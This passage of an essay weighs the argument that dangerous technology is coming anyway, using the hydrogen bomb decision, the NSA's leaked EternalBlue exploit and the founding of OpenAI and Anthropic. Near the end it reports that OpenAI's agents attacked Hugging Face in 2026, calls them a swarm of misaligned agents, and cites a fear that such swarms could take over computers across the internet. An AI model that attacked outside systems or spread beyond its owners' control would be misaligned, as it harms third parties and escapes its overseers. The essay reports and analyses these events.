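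The physicist Edward Teller had been the Super's leading advocate for years. In 1945 he told Fermi that if such a bomb was possible, nobody could do more than delay it by some years. This is a very pure form of the replaceability argument. In York's summary, the advocates held that Soviet success was only a matter of time, so abstaining would make the United States a second-class power at best and amount to surrender at worst. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, also considered it intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the bomb when the United States did not.

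Strauss made a more personal argument that November in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*. He agreed that the Super would be a weapon of mass destruction on a new scale, but recalled that in 1941 scientists had said much the same about the atomic bomb. He added that in June 1945 some members of the advisory committee had called fusion one of the most important subjects to study. His talks with military experts led him to think the bomb could destroy a large enemy force or stop a landing on American shores.

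Another document that the State Department published contains more of the advocates' arguments. They argued that some enemy factories lay too far apart for atomic bombs to destroy efficiently. They answered the charge of genocide by saying that the United States could warn a city's inhabitants to leave before bombing it. That reply assumes that people could evacuate in time and had somewhere to go, and it doesn't address fallout.

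Truman sided with the advocates and announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the Super would continue. Fuchs had confessed to spying a few days earlier, too late to influence the decision, but advocates then used his confession to argue for faster work.

Nobody yet knew how to make the weapon. In August, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) reported that it was still impossible to tell whether any such bomb was feasible. In the spring of 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam solved the problem by proposing a two-stage bomb, in which radiation from an atomic bomb at one end of a heavy case would compress a separate fusion charge at the other.

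### Who got there first

These were the main tests that followed. One megaton equals the energy of a million tons of TNT, or 1,000 kilotons.

| Date | Country | Test | Yield | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | about 10 megatons | Two-stage experiment, too heavy to drop |
| November 1952 | United States | King | 500 kilotons | Large atomic bomb, no fusion |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Layer cake | 400 kilotons | Single-stage bomb with some fusion |
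| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 megatons | Two-stage design that aircraft could carry |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | 1.6 megatons | Two-stage bomb, dropped from an aircraft |

People still argue over whether the Soviet bomb of 1953, named for its alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel, counts as a hydrogen bomb. In one sense it put the Soviet Union ahead, because it could fit in an aircraft, whereas Mike weighed some 80 tons. But *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) explains that fusion supplied only about a fifth of its energy and that the design's yield could not be increased indefinitely. The paper adds that American officials had political reasons to play down the Soviet device. For York's purposes, the important comparison is with King, an ordinary atomic bomb that was more powerful and was tested nine months earlier.

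### What waiting would have cost

York tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice and the Soviet Union had taken no notice. This is a demanding test of restraint because it assumes no goodwill from Stalin.

In York's account, the Americans would have kept improving their atomic bombs, so they would still have had something like King when the layer cake exploded in August 1953. They would have detected fusion in the fallout and started a crash programme. By then they would have had three more years of theory, results from the boosting tests, and much better computers.

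In what York called the worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would have tested its two-stage bomb in November 1955, as it actually did, and the United States would have tested its own between September 1955 and April 1956. A few months either way would have mattered little, because it takes years to turn a prototype into an arsenal and American factories could produce more. York thought it more likely that the Soviet bomb would have slipped to 1957 or 1958, since Soviet scientists would have had no American tests to learn from. He also saw a chance, well under one half, that the invention would have come late enough for Eisenhower and Khrushchev to agree to do without it.

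York's timetable assumes that Americans would have found the two-stage design about as fast in his scenario as they actually did. If they had taken two years longer, the Soviet Union might have been the only country with multi-megaton bombs until 1958. York answered that the atomic stockpile would have kept the United States safe even then, which relies on the committee's original claim.

The Soviet archives, which opened after York wrote, support the advocates on one important point. *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, in which Goncharov drew on the Soviet leadership's papers, shows that the Soviet work was well under way before Truman made his decision. A group of theorists began studying fusion in June 1946. In March 1948 Fuchs handed over a detailed description of the early American design, and that June the Soviet government ordered scientists to find out whether a hydrogen bomb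 was feasible. Andrei Sakharov conceived the "layer cake" design that autumn. A conference in June 1949 adopted a two-year research plan.

All of this happened before Oppenheimer's committee met. The majority had written that it was by no means certain the Russians would produce a Super within a decade, but they produced one in six years. It also seems unlikely that American restraint would have stopped them. Amok Dispatch, in a short review of Holloway's book, reports that Holloway doubted Stalin would have reciprocated, given his "malevolent and suspicious personality". This counts against the Fermi–Rabi pledge and York's most hopeful outcome, but not against York's other two cases, in which the Soviet Union goes ahead regardless.

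The same archives show that American decisions did speed up the Soviet programme. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw it, made no new administrative decisions on the June recommendations until the day of Truman's announcement. Within four days, according to Goncharov in *The Race Accelerates*, his special committee was discussing the hydrogen bomb. On 26 February the government ordered a one-megaton layer cake for 1954. In a covering letter Beria argued that the Soviet Union needed the bomb because its enemy was going to have one. Holloway summed up the Soviet attitude as "They have this, we must have this," which is an example of the security dilemma.

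The Soviet hydrogen bomb programme would probably have grown in 1950 even without Truman's decision, though perhaps less suddenly. Until August 1949 Beria was busy with the atomic bomb, which a hydrogen bomb needs as its trigger. The Soviet weapons laboratory was also assigning more theorists to the hydrogen bomb in December 1949, before Truman announced his decision. Soviet writers did not cite that decision as a stimulus and put more weight on internal pressures, according to a research note in *International Security*.

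American tests had a mixed effect too. York suspected that fallout from Mike had given Soviet scientists clues to the design, but Holloway says they were not even sure that Mike had involved fusion. They learned more from Bravo. The size of the explosion convinced them that an effective design existed. They had given up on the early American idea and could not enlarge the layer cake enough, so only a two-stage bomb remained, and they worked out how to build one in March and April 1954. But Sakharov and a colleague had sketched a two-stage bomb that January, before Bravo, and Wellerstein and Geist think the idea grew out of the layer cake. American success seems to have sped up a search that had already begun, so the delay York estimated, until 1957 or 1958, looks too long.

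Espionage helped the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme less than the atomic one. The physicist Hans Bethe argued in 1952 that anyone who followed Fuchs's information would fail, because every important point in the early American programme had been wrong. Teller disagreed. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, concluded from the archives that Bethe was right about the design, which Soviet scientists pursued without success until early 1954. However, the stolen reports were what first prompted Soviet interest in fusion.

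The advocates were right that the threat was coming, but their inference that the United States had to start at once was much less convincing. Even in York's worst plausible case, the two countries would have been roughly level in 1956, and the United States would still have had its larger atomic stockpile. Truman could not have known this, however. Holloway notes that the United States had no information about the Soviet fusion programme until the test of August 1953, and without that information it may have been reasonable for Truman to prefer an early start.

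### How far the case applies to AI

A hydrogen bomb cannot shoot down an aircraft or shelter a city. It protects its owner, if at all, by deterring attacks with the threat of retaliation, which requires an enemy who has something to lose and whom the victim can identify. A thief who copies a model's weights may stay anonymous, and a terrorist may not care about retaliation. The committee's claim that a country could answer a newer weapon with older ones therefore does not show that older AI models can stop attacks by newer ones. Nor did the advocates show that matching a rival's weapon blocks an attack, since the Super could not block one. An AI model that finds and repairs flaws in software can protect people directly, and its value should be judged by how well it does so.

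A bomb also does nothing until someone sets it off. The Super carried serious risks even when its builders controlled it, and fallout from the Bravo test sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. AI agents, by contrast, can take many steps without a person approving each one, so a developer that builds one for defence also has to defend against it.

AI models are also easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Even with plans of the Nagasaki bomb, the Soviet Union needed an enormous workforce and four years after Hiroshima to build its own. Someone who steals a model's weights can skip nearly all the work of developing it.

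York's case for waiting relied on the United States having instruments that could detect a rival's test and enough industry to catch up quickly. Advocates of a "Manhattan Project" for AI tend to assume that neither advantage would be available. Detection is doubtful, because training a model produces no fallout for other countries to collect, and a company can keep its best model secret. The ability to catch up varies by developer. One with far more computing power than its rivals could more safely wait until they came close, if it could tell when they did.

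## EternalBlue, a government exploit that was stolen and reused

Anyone who copies a hacking tool can use it the same day, whereas a country that steals the plans for a hydrogen bomb still has to build one. The US National Security Agency (NSA) used a tool called EternalBlue for more than five years to break into computers running Microsoft Windows. The NSA kept the tool to gather foreign intelligence, although it also helps protect American government networks and so had a reason to have Microsoft repair the flaw behind it. In 2017, after the tool leaked, other people used it in two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record.

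### Flaws and exploits

Some software flaws let an outsider take control of the computer. An exploit is code that takes advantage of such a flaw. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day if the software's maker has not yet released a repair, or patch. The name refers to the number of days the maker has known about the flaw. An exploit for a zero-day works even against an organisation that installs every update promptly.

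Turning a flaw into a reliable exploit takes extra work. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, examined more than 200 exploits from a private research group. After finding a flaw, the group typically needed another 22 days to build a working exploit, and the slowest took more than two and a half years.

An agency that finds a flaw can either tell the software's maker, who can repair it for everyone, or stay silent and build an exploit. It can't do both for long, because the exploit stops working wherever people install the patch.

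### From secret tool to worldwide attack

Much of what the public knows about the NSA's use of EternalBlue comes from former employees who spoke anonymously to the Washington Post. The Daily Herald also ran the Post's article, under the title *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. The NSA did not comment.

At first the tool often crashed the computers it attacked, so its users nicknamed it "EternalBlueScreen" and needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target. The NSA later made it more stable. One former employee called the intelligence it brought in "unreal", and another compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". Some officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft. They also worried that a target might notice the exploit and turn it on the United States, which would have left the whole Defense Department vulnerable.

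In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published its first set of NSA tools. How the group got them is unclear. Former officials told the Post that the tools were identical to ones taken by Harold Martin, a former NSA contractor whom the FBI arrested later that month. After learning that someone had stolen EternalBlue too, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April.

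On 12 May a ransomware program called WannaCry began to spread, encrypting victims' files and demanding payment to unlock them. Its makers had combined EternalBlue with code that copied the program from one computer to the next without anyone clicking on anything. The attack disrupted hospitals in Britain, the Interior Ministry in Russia and tax offices in Brazil. Fortune (2017) reported victims in at least 150 countries, and SC Magazine's *Global outcry following NSA's handling of hacking tool which led to WannaCry* put the number of infected computers above 300,000. Estimates of the losses ran from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion.

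NotPetya followed on 27 June. It began in Ukraine and spread through multinational companies' networks, using EternalBlue among other methods. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no practical way to recover their files even if they paid. A White House estimate put the damage at about $10 billion. All these loss figures are rough, since most of the losses came from interrupted business.

The US government later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. If it was right, two of the states that the NSA was supposed to help defend against had used an American intelligence tool in their attacks.

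### The case for keeping the flaw secret

Richard Ledgett, who retired as the NSA's deputy director shortly before WannaCry, said that disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament" and that it was "nonsense" to think everything would then be fine. Other countries would keep collecting exploits, and the United States would lose a way of watching them. That November, Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, similarly argued for keeping some flaws to use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (National Cryptologic Foundation, *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017).

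This is a serious argument about intelligence. Reading an enemy's messages can reveal an attack before it happens, and the former employees clearly valued EternalBlue highly. But the value of what it collected is secret, so outsiders can't weigh it against the damage.

The comparison with disarmament is weaker. A country that scraps its missiles leaves its rivals' missiles intact, but a patch also disables any exploit a rival has built for the same flaw. If the rival relies on a different flaw, an American exploit can't block the attack, although it might help American spies learn of the attack in advance.

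Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA until 2014, said the agency reported about 90% of the flaws it found. That figure counts a minor flaw in an obscure program the same as the one behind EternalBlue, so it doesn't show how dangerous the unreported flaws were. The flaws an agency most wants to keep are likely to be among the most dangerous. Samir Jain, a former White House cyber official, pointed out that a flaw in widely used software can give access to more targets and also do more harm if it gets out.

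Two days after WannaCry began, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticised the government in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*. He compared the leak to thieves stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military, and noted that flaws the CIA had stored had also appeared on WikiLeaks that year. He wanted governments to report flaws to software makers instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them. Microsoft had made the faulty software and had an interest in drawing attention to the NSA's part. But Alexander, who defended the agency's disclosure record, agreed that the government had to protect its tools much better.

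### How the government decides

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw. "Equities" means the competing interests of different agencies. For years the NSA weighed these interests internally, but in the spring of 2014 the Obama administration set up a process in which the NSA, FBI, CIA and Department of Homeland Security considered flaws together.

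The Trump administration published the rules for deciding whether to disclose security flaws on 15 November 2017, partly in response to criticism that attackers had used flaws the government had kept secret. The rules apply to newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known. An agency that finds one must describe it, identify the affected products and recommend whether to share the information, according to *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favours disclosure "absent a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw.

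The official default is therefore to tell the maker about a flaw, and an agency that wants to keep one secret has to justify it. How much this restrains the agencies depends on what they accept as an overriding interest, which the public rarely sees. The NSA also runs the process's secretariat, as Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* notes, even though it stands to lose some of its best tools through disclosure.

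EternalBlue shows how such a process can come too late to do more than limit the damage from a leak. A former official told the Post that after the first leak in August 2016, the administration decided to warn the affected companies because the tools had lost much of their intelligence value. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) criticized the NSA for apparently using the process only once it could no longer prevent publication.

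### How often two people find the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret is riskier if somebody else is likely to find it. The Heartbleed flaw, for example, went unnoticed for years in software that protected much of the web's traffic, and then two teams found it within days of each other. Two studies in 2017 tried to measure how often different people find the same flaw.

Ablon and Bogart took the private group's exploits from 2002 to 2016 and checked how many of the underlying flaws other people had found and made public. The share was 5.7% of the flaws in the stock in a typical year, under 1% in a typical 90-day period, and about 40% over the full 14 years. People can therefore cite the study to call rediscovery either rare or common, depending on the period they choose.

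The NSA kept EternalBlue for more than five years. If 5.7% of flaws become public each year, about a quarter would do so in that time. But Ablon and Bogart also estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average, assuming a constant risk of discovery. This implies a risk of about 13% a year and a roughly even chance of discovery over five years. The estimates differ partly because 5.7% is a median, which a few years with many discoveries barely affect, and partly because they cover somewhat different sets of exploits. The higher estimate deserves at least as much attention for a tool that an agency wants to keep that long.

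Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used a different method in *Taking Stock*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center. They examined 2,679 serious flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, the software that contained Heartbleed, and counted a flaw as rediscovered if two separate parties had reported it to the developer. Overall, 12.7% of the flaws were rediscovered. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. It was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, but the OpenSSL records were patchy and missed even the double discovery of Heartbleed. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

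These figures correct an earlier version from that July, in which Herr and colleagues wrongly counted some duplicate Chrome reports that came from Google's own automated testing or from one person reporting a flaw twice. The correction lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

The studies disagree partly because they cover different flaws. The private group wanted flaws it could exploit, and often looked for them in different ways from the people who report bugs to companies. Many of those people use similar automated tools, so they tend to find the same flaws. Ablon and Bogart's sample is probably closer to an intelligence agency's collection, but it is small and other researchers can't inspect it. Herr and colleagues had more data and published it, but concluded that they could not confidently apply their rates to the NSA's stock. They noted that someone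 else had already found one of five serious flaws in a Shadow Brokers leak, a rate of 20%, but advised readers to be sceptical of so small a sample.

Neither study could count people who found a flaw and told nobody. A Russian or Chinese agency that found the same flaw as the NSA would have good reason to keep it secret, so the overlap that matters most to the NSA is unknown. Ablon and Bogart thought it might be higher or lower than the overlap they measured.

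The argument for building dangerous AI for defence relies on attackers being likely to get it anyway. But when attackers are likely to find a software flaw, that is a reason for an agency to tell the software's maker and give up the exploit. If others are unlikely to find the flaw, keeping it secret is safer, but theft or a leak from the agency then becomes one of the main ways an attacker could get the exploit. The agency's security therefore matters more, and the NSA failed to keep EternalBlue secure.

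### Finding a flaw without keeping a weapon

The NSA's skill at finding flaws was useful for defence, because somebody has to find a flaw before the maker can fix it. Building an exploit can also help by showing how serious the flaw is and letting security teams test their own systems. But the NSA could have done both and then told Microsoft. Keeping a working exploit secret for years was a separate decision, which served intelligence gathering and left every unpatched Windows computer exposed.

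Disclosing the flaw would not have ended the NSA's spying either. Ablon and Bogart suggested that because exploits tend to last for years, an agency may need only a few for each piece of software and could report similar flaws to the maker. Former NSA employees' praise for EternalBlue suggests that it may have been so much better than the alternatives that the agency would have lost a great deal by giving it up. That would justify keeping it for some time, but an agency has to weigh the benefit against the risk of theft, which continues for as long as the tool exists.

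The Shadow Brokers published the stolen exploit as a finished tool that even a novice could use. If they had revealed only the flaw, attackers would still have needed time and skill to build one.

### The patch that many victims had not installed

Microsoft's patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck, so the late disclosure did protect people who had installed the update from EternalBlue. Smith wrote that customers shared responsibility for keeping their systems current, but admitted that updates can be a "formidable practical challenge". A hospital can't casually restart the computers that run its scanners, and old equipment may depend on software that an update would break.

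Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, thought the disclosure process had worked but that a senior official should have told the public how urgent the patch was. That might have helped, but the Shadow Brokers' publication of the exploit in April also warned anyone who followed security news, and many organisations had still not acted a month later.

If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw when it first found it, users would have had years to install the patch, as The Conversation's *Should spies use secret software vulnerabilities?* argues. Early disclosure would have left far fewer computers exposed and kept a finished exploit out of novices' hands. But some users would still not have installed the patch, and skilled attackers could have studied it to find the flaw. The 22 days in Ablon and Bogart's study suggest how quickly they might then have built their own exploit.

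Repairing flaws quickly matters just as much when AI finds them. One AI that finds flaws is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public and gave to defenders in 2026.

NotPetya struck 105 days after the patch was released, when the WannaCry attack had already made the need for it clear. NotPetya could also steal passwords from an infected computer and use them to log in to others on the same network, including patched ones. A company that had patched nearly all its computers could therefore still lose most of them because it had missed one.

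## OpenAI and Anthropic, founded to be the safer developers

OpenAI and Anthropic are a more direct test of the argument from defence than EternalBlue, because their founders gave the dangers of powerful AI as a reason for building it themselves. The NSA built EternalBlue to spy on foreign targets, and any benefit to defence was indirect. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and left to start a company that they thought would take safety more seriously.

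### Someone other than Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public after Musk sued OpenAI (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would recruit many of the field's top 50 or so people. He suggested that the technology could belong to the world through a nonprofit, while the staff earned what they might at a start-up (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*).

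Google had owned DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, since 2014. Musk feared that its co-founder Demis Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", according to *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* (Tom's Hardware). He told Altman that the idea of starting a new lab was "probably worth a conversation", and about six months later they founded OpenAI.

Altman was applying the replaceability argument to a company, and he had better evidence than most people who use it, because DeepMind already existed and did not depend on anything he did. He also considered the possibility that nobody would build AI, which the British army's memorandum on the Seistan railway had left out, although he dismissed it in a sentence. But he gave Musk no reason to think that a second laboratory would stop or slow the first. If Google carried on, there would be two such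 projects instead of one. Coming first helps only if the first powerful AI determines who controls what follows, and in models of technology races that belief leads competitors to drop their precautions.

The argument also has no stopping point, because anyone who distrusts the existing developers can use it to justify starting another. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. In the earlier example of a race between identical teams, adding a fourth team raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 75%. Each founder would say their team was different, but in that example even a team that never cuts corners does little good without a very long lead.

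### A promise to stand aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

Standing aside is one of the few things a careful developer can do alone that clearly helps in the race model. If one of two equal racers withdraws, the other has no reason to cut corners, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to zero. But OpenAI's promise to do so had weaknesses. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to finishing, and a company that considers itself the most careful will seldom judge a rival careful enough. The same charter also said OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy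 alone would not be enough, so it would keep racing until a developer it trusted had nearly finished.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) still cited the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as evidence that the company's incentives were sound. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured into a for-profit company. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reported that the principles published in April 2026 leave out the promise to stand aside. *OpenAI redefines its mission*, from the German technology site heise, also described a change of focus since 2018, with strong emphasis now on economic benefits.

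Leaving the promise out of a new document doesn't formally revoke it, but OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause either. Anthropic would have been the obvious company for OpenAI to help, since OpenAI knew its founders well and its stated purpose was safety, but the two companies compete for the same customers instead.

### Anthropic's case for frontier research

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out the reasoning behind the company, including its version of the claim that dangerous AI is coming anyway. Anthropic wrote that it might prefer the transition to advanced AI to take centuries rather than years or decades, but had to prepare for "the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for".

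Anthropic trained large models mainly for research. Some dangers might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to criticise and revise its answers according to written principles. Researchers also need to see how such methods change as models grow. Anthropic also expected that, if large models were very dangerous, only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of the danger.

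Anthropic acknowledged that research meant to make AI safe could speed up the arrival of dangerous AI, but also that a safety group working only with weak models would make slow progress. As a compromise, it generally did not publish its work on making models more capable. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research, and began deploying Claude only when the gap between it and the best public models had shrunk.

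That delay was a small natural test of the replaceability argument. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so Anthropic's restraint kept chatbots of that kind from the public for some months at most. This supports the view that one company's restraint changes little. But OpenAI, which made the restraint futile, was also founded to be safer than Google.

Anthropic's strategy depends on three claims: that people can't study dangerous models without having them, that a leading developer can set norms for the rest, and that such a developer can defend others.

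The claim about research has become more convincing as models have improved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), compared studying alignment risks on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right about the 2023 models, researchers could learn little from that year's frontier models about the dangers that worried Anthropic most, even though the company gave such research as a major reason for its existence at the time. Anthropic could answer that it had to build the team and the methods before more informative models arrived.

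Studying a model also takes access to it, and someone has to build it first, but the researchers who study it don't have to work for the builder. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. METR, a nonprofit, evaluates frontier models without training any of its own. Outside researchers give up control, however, because they see only what a developer agrees to show them. An employee can examine a model while it is still in training and argue for stopping.

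### What Anthropic promised about the frontier

People still disagree about whether Anthropic promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and no public document settles what its leaders said in private. Some say the leaders told some supporters in the early years that the company would build models near the frontier without advancing it. People who remembered such assurances complained in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus with published test scores above those of OpenAI's GPT-4. Others say the company never made that commitment and that the promises it did make were in its published policies.

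Anthropic's writing from 2023 fits either account. The company said it generally did not publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and it described delaying Claude. A reader could fairly take the two passages together as a promise to hold back, but they describe the company's practice, and neither limits how strong a released model could be.

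Later releases made the dispute largely moot. By September 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) was describing Anthropic as winning the race, with two profitable quarters and a share offering on the way. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the company's core views, Andy Matuschak had complained that the company said nothing about incentives. He expected its founders, funders and staff to face enormous pressure to accelerate, and thought a claim to resist that pressure needed a long justification. Anthropic sells access to its models to pay for training the next ones, and customers tend to want the best model available, so the company would have found it hard to stay behind the frontier and still afford to study it.

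### The pledge to pause

In March 2023 Anthropic said it also planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to letting an independent organisation evaluate its models and its safety.

The first of these became the Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, Anthropic tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It sorts the required protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and promised not to go ahead with a model until the matching protections were ready.

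An early dispute concerned a detail of the original policy, a promise to define ASL-4 by the time Anthropic reached ASL-3. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first model to need ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not kept this promise. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy, which few outsiders are likely to have read.

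Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further by dropping Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also thought that a single company could not provide some of the protections for the most capable models. It would publish plans for its safety work and regular risk reports in place of the pledge.

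Altman told Musk the same thing in 2015, and it is now used as a reason not to stop. It also makes Anthropic more like the leading team in the race model where capabilities are public, whose precautions depend on its lead, than like the careful team that never lowers its precautions.

Critics read the change as evidence that Anthropic would keep the pledge only while it required no sacrifice. The company made the promise when its models were too weak to trigger it, and withdrew it as they became dangerous. Anthropic may well be right about pausing alone, but it already had competitors in 2023, when it offered the pledge as a reason to trust the company. If it foresaw the problem, it could have written the exception into the first version.

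### Better norms or a faster race

Other leading developers adopted frameworks like Anthropic's scaling policy, as Obsolete noted, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results. These are improvements over 2022, when developers published much less about how they would handle dangerous capabilities.

It is hard to say how much credit Anthropic deserves for these frameworks. The group now called METR, which had no frontier model of its own, helped develop the idea of a scaling policy. Governments were also pressing for such policies, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them. Several would probably have done so if Anthropic had never existed, though perhaps later or with vaguer thresholds.

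Some of the evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic accelerated the race comes from the research Anthropic's founders did at OpenAI and their later departure. In 2019, several of them worked out scaling laws, which showed that a model's performance improves predictably with its size and the amount of training data. The same team then led the training of GPT-3. OpenAI published both pieces of work, so anyone with enough money could see what to spend it on, much as Soviet physicists learned from the Bravo test that an effective design existed. When the team left to found Anthropic, the race gained a second company that could train such models.

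Safety research contributed too. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and made chatbots like ChatGPT much more useful. Anthropic acknowledged that people debate whether this "really" was safety research and argued that it was, because later methods built on it. The technique can be safety research and still have made chatbots more useful, and this may be a case of the risk compensation that *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes.

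Rivals' release dates are further evidence of this. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023, and Anthropic released Claude in March. Google already had the underlying technology, so ChatGPT probably affected when Google released a chatbot more than whether it did. Large investments followed. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that xAI had raised $20 billion in one round and that Anthropic had filed a draft for a share offering.

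None of this proves that the two companies caused the acceleration. Spending on computing for the largest models was already rising steeply in the mid-2010s, and the same investors might have invested in Google or another start-up instead. Historians of the hydrogen bomb could read a letter in which Beria cited the enemy's bomb as a reason to build a Soviet one, but outsiders have few such documents from the AI companies. The best available are the 2015 emails, which show that DeepMind's lead helped lead to OpenAI's founding.

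Public evidence that the two companies sped up AI development is somewhat stronger than the evidence that they improved safety norms. Rivals spent billions of dollars on similar models, while most safety frameworks are voluntary and companies can rewrite their own, as Anthropic did. None of this evidence shows what the field would look like without the two companies.

### Defending others

Defence played a smaller part in the founding of either company than the phrase "safer developer" suggests. Altman's email was about who would control AI. In the worst case, where nobody can make advanced AI safe, Anthropic planned to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent dangerous systems from being built. That is a strategy of denial, although the company collecting the evidence would itself be training frontier models.

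The clearest test of whether a leading developer can protect other people with its strongest model came only in 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview. That summer, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, so a leading developer may also have to defend others against its own models.

### Amodei's call for a slower pace

In January 2026 Amodei still called stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, untenable. On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet.

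Amodei did not propose to halt training. He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and for outsiders to confirm that they had. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise forbid it.
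3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei thought that an extra year or two, well spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. That view is in some tension with Anthropic's decision, less than seven months earlier, to drop the promise to pause from its scaling policy. Amodei could say that the old pledge required Anthropic to stop alone, whereas he was now asking everyone to slow down together. But if the danger was as close as he described, Anthropic dropped its promise shortly before it might have mattered most.

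Altman wrote the same day that he agreed with Amodei and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators with "employee-like access". Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis was also supportive, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent auditors but did not want a handful of companies to control the frontier. Unlike Amodei, Altman saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work on shared safety standards.

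The speed of Altman's reply looks like good evidence that a leader can set norms, at least for evaluators. It is weaker evidence on pacing, because he had already reached that view. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that after the attack on Hugging Face he had said on a podcast that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to harden itself. OpenAI researchers had also signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. That accident may have done more to change minds than either company's example.

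Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, but he did not think the industry should police itself, especially not with the leading company guiding it. If every company slowed down, Anthropic would tend to keep its lead. That is a good reason to want someone else to write the rules, but it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger.

### Evaluators inside the companies

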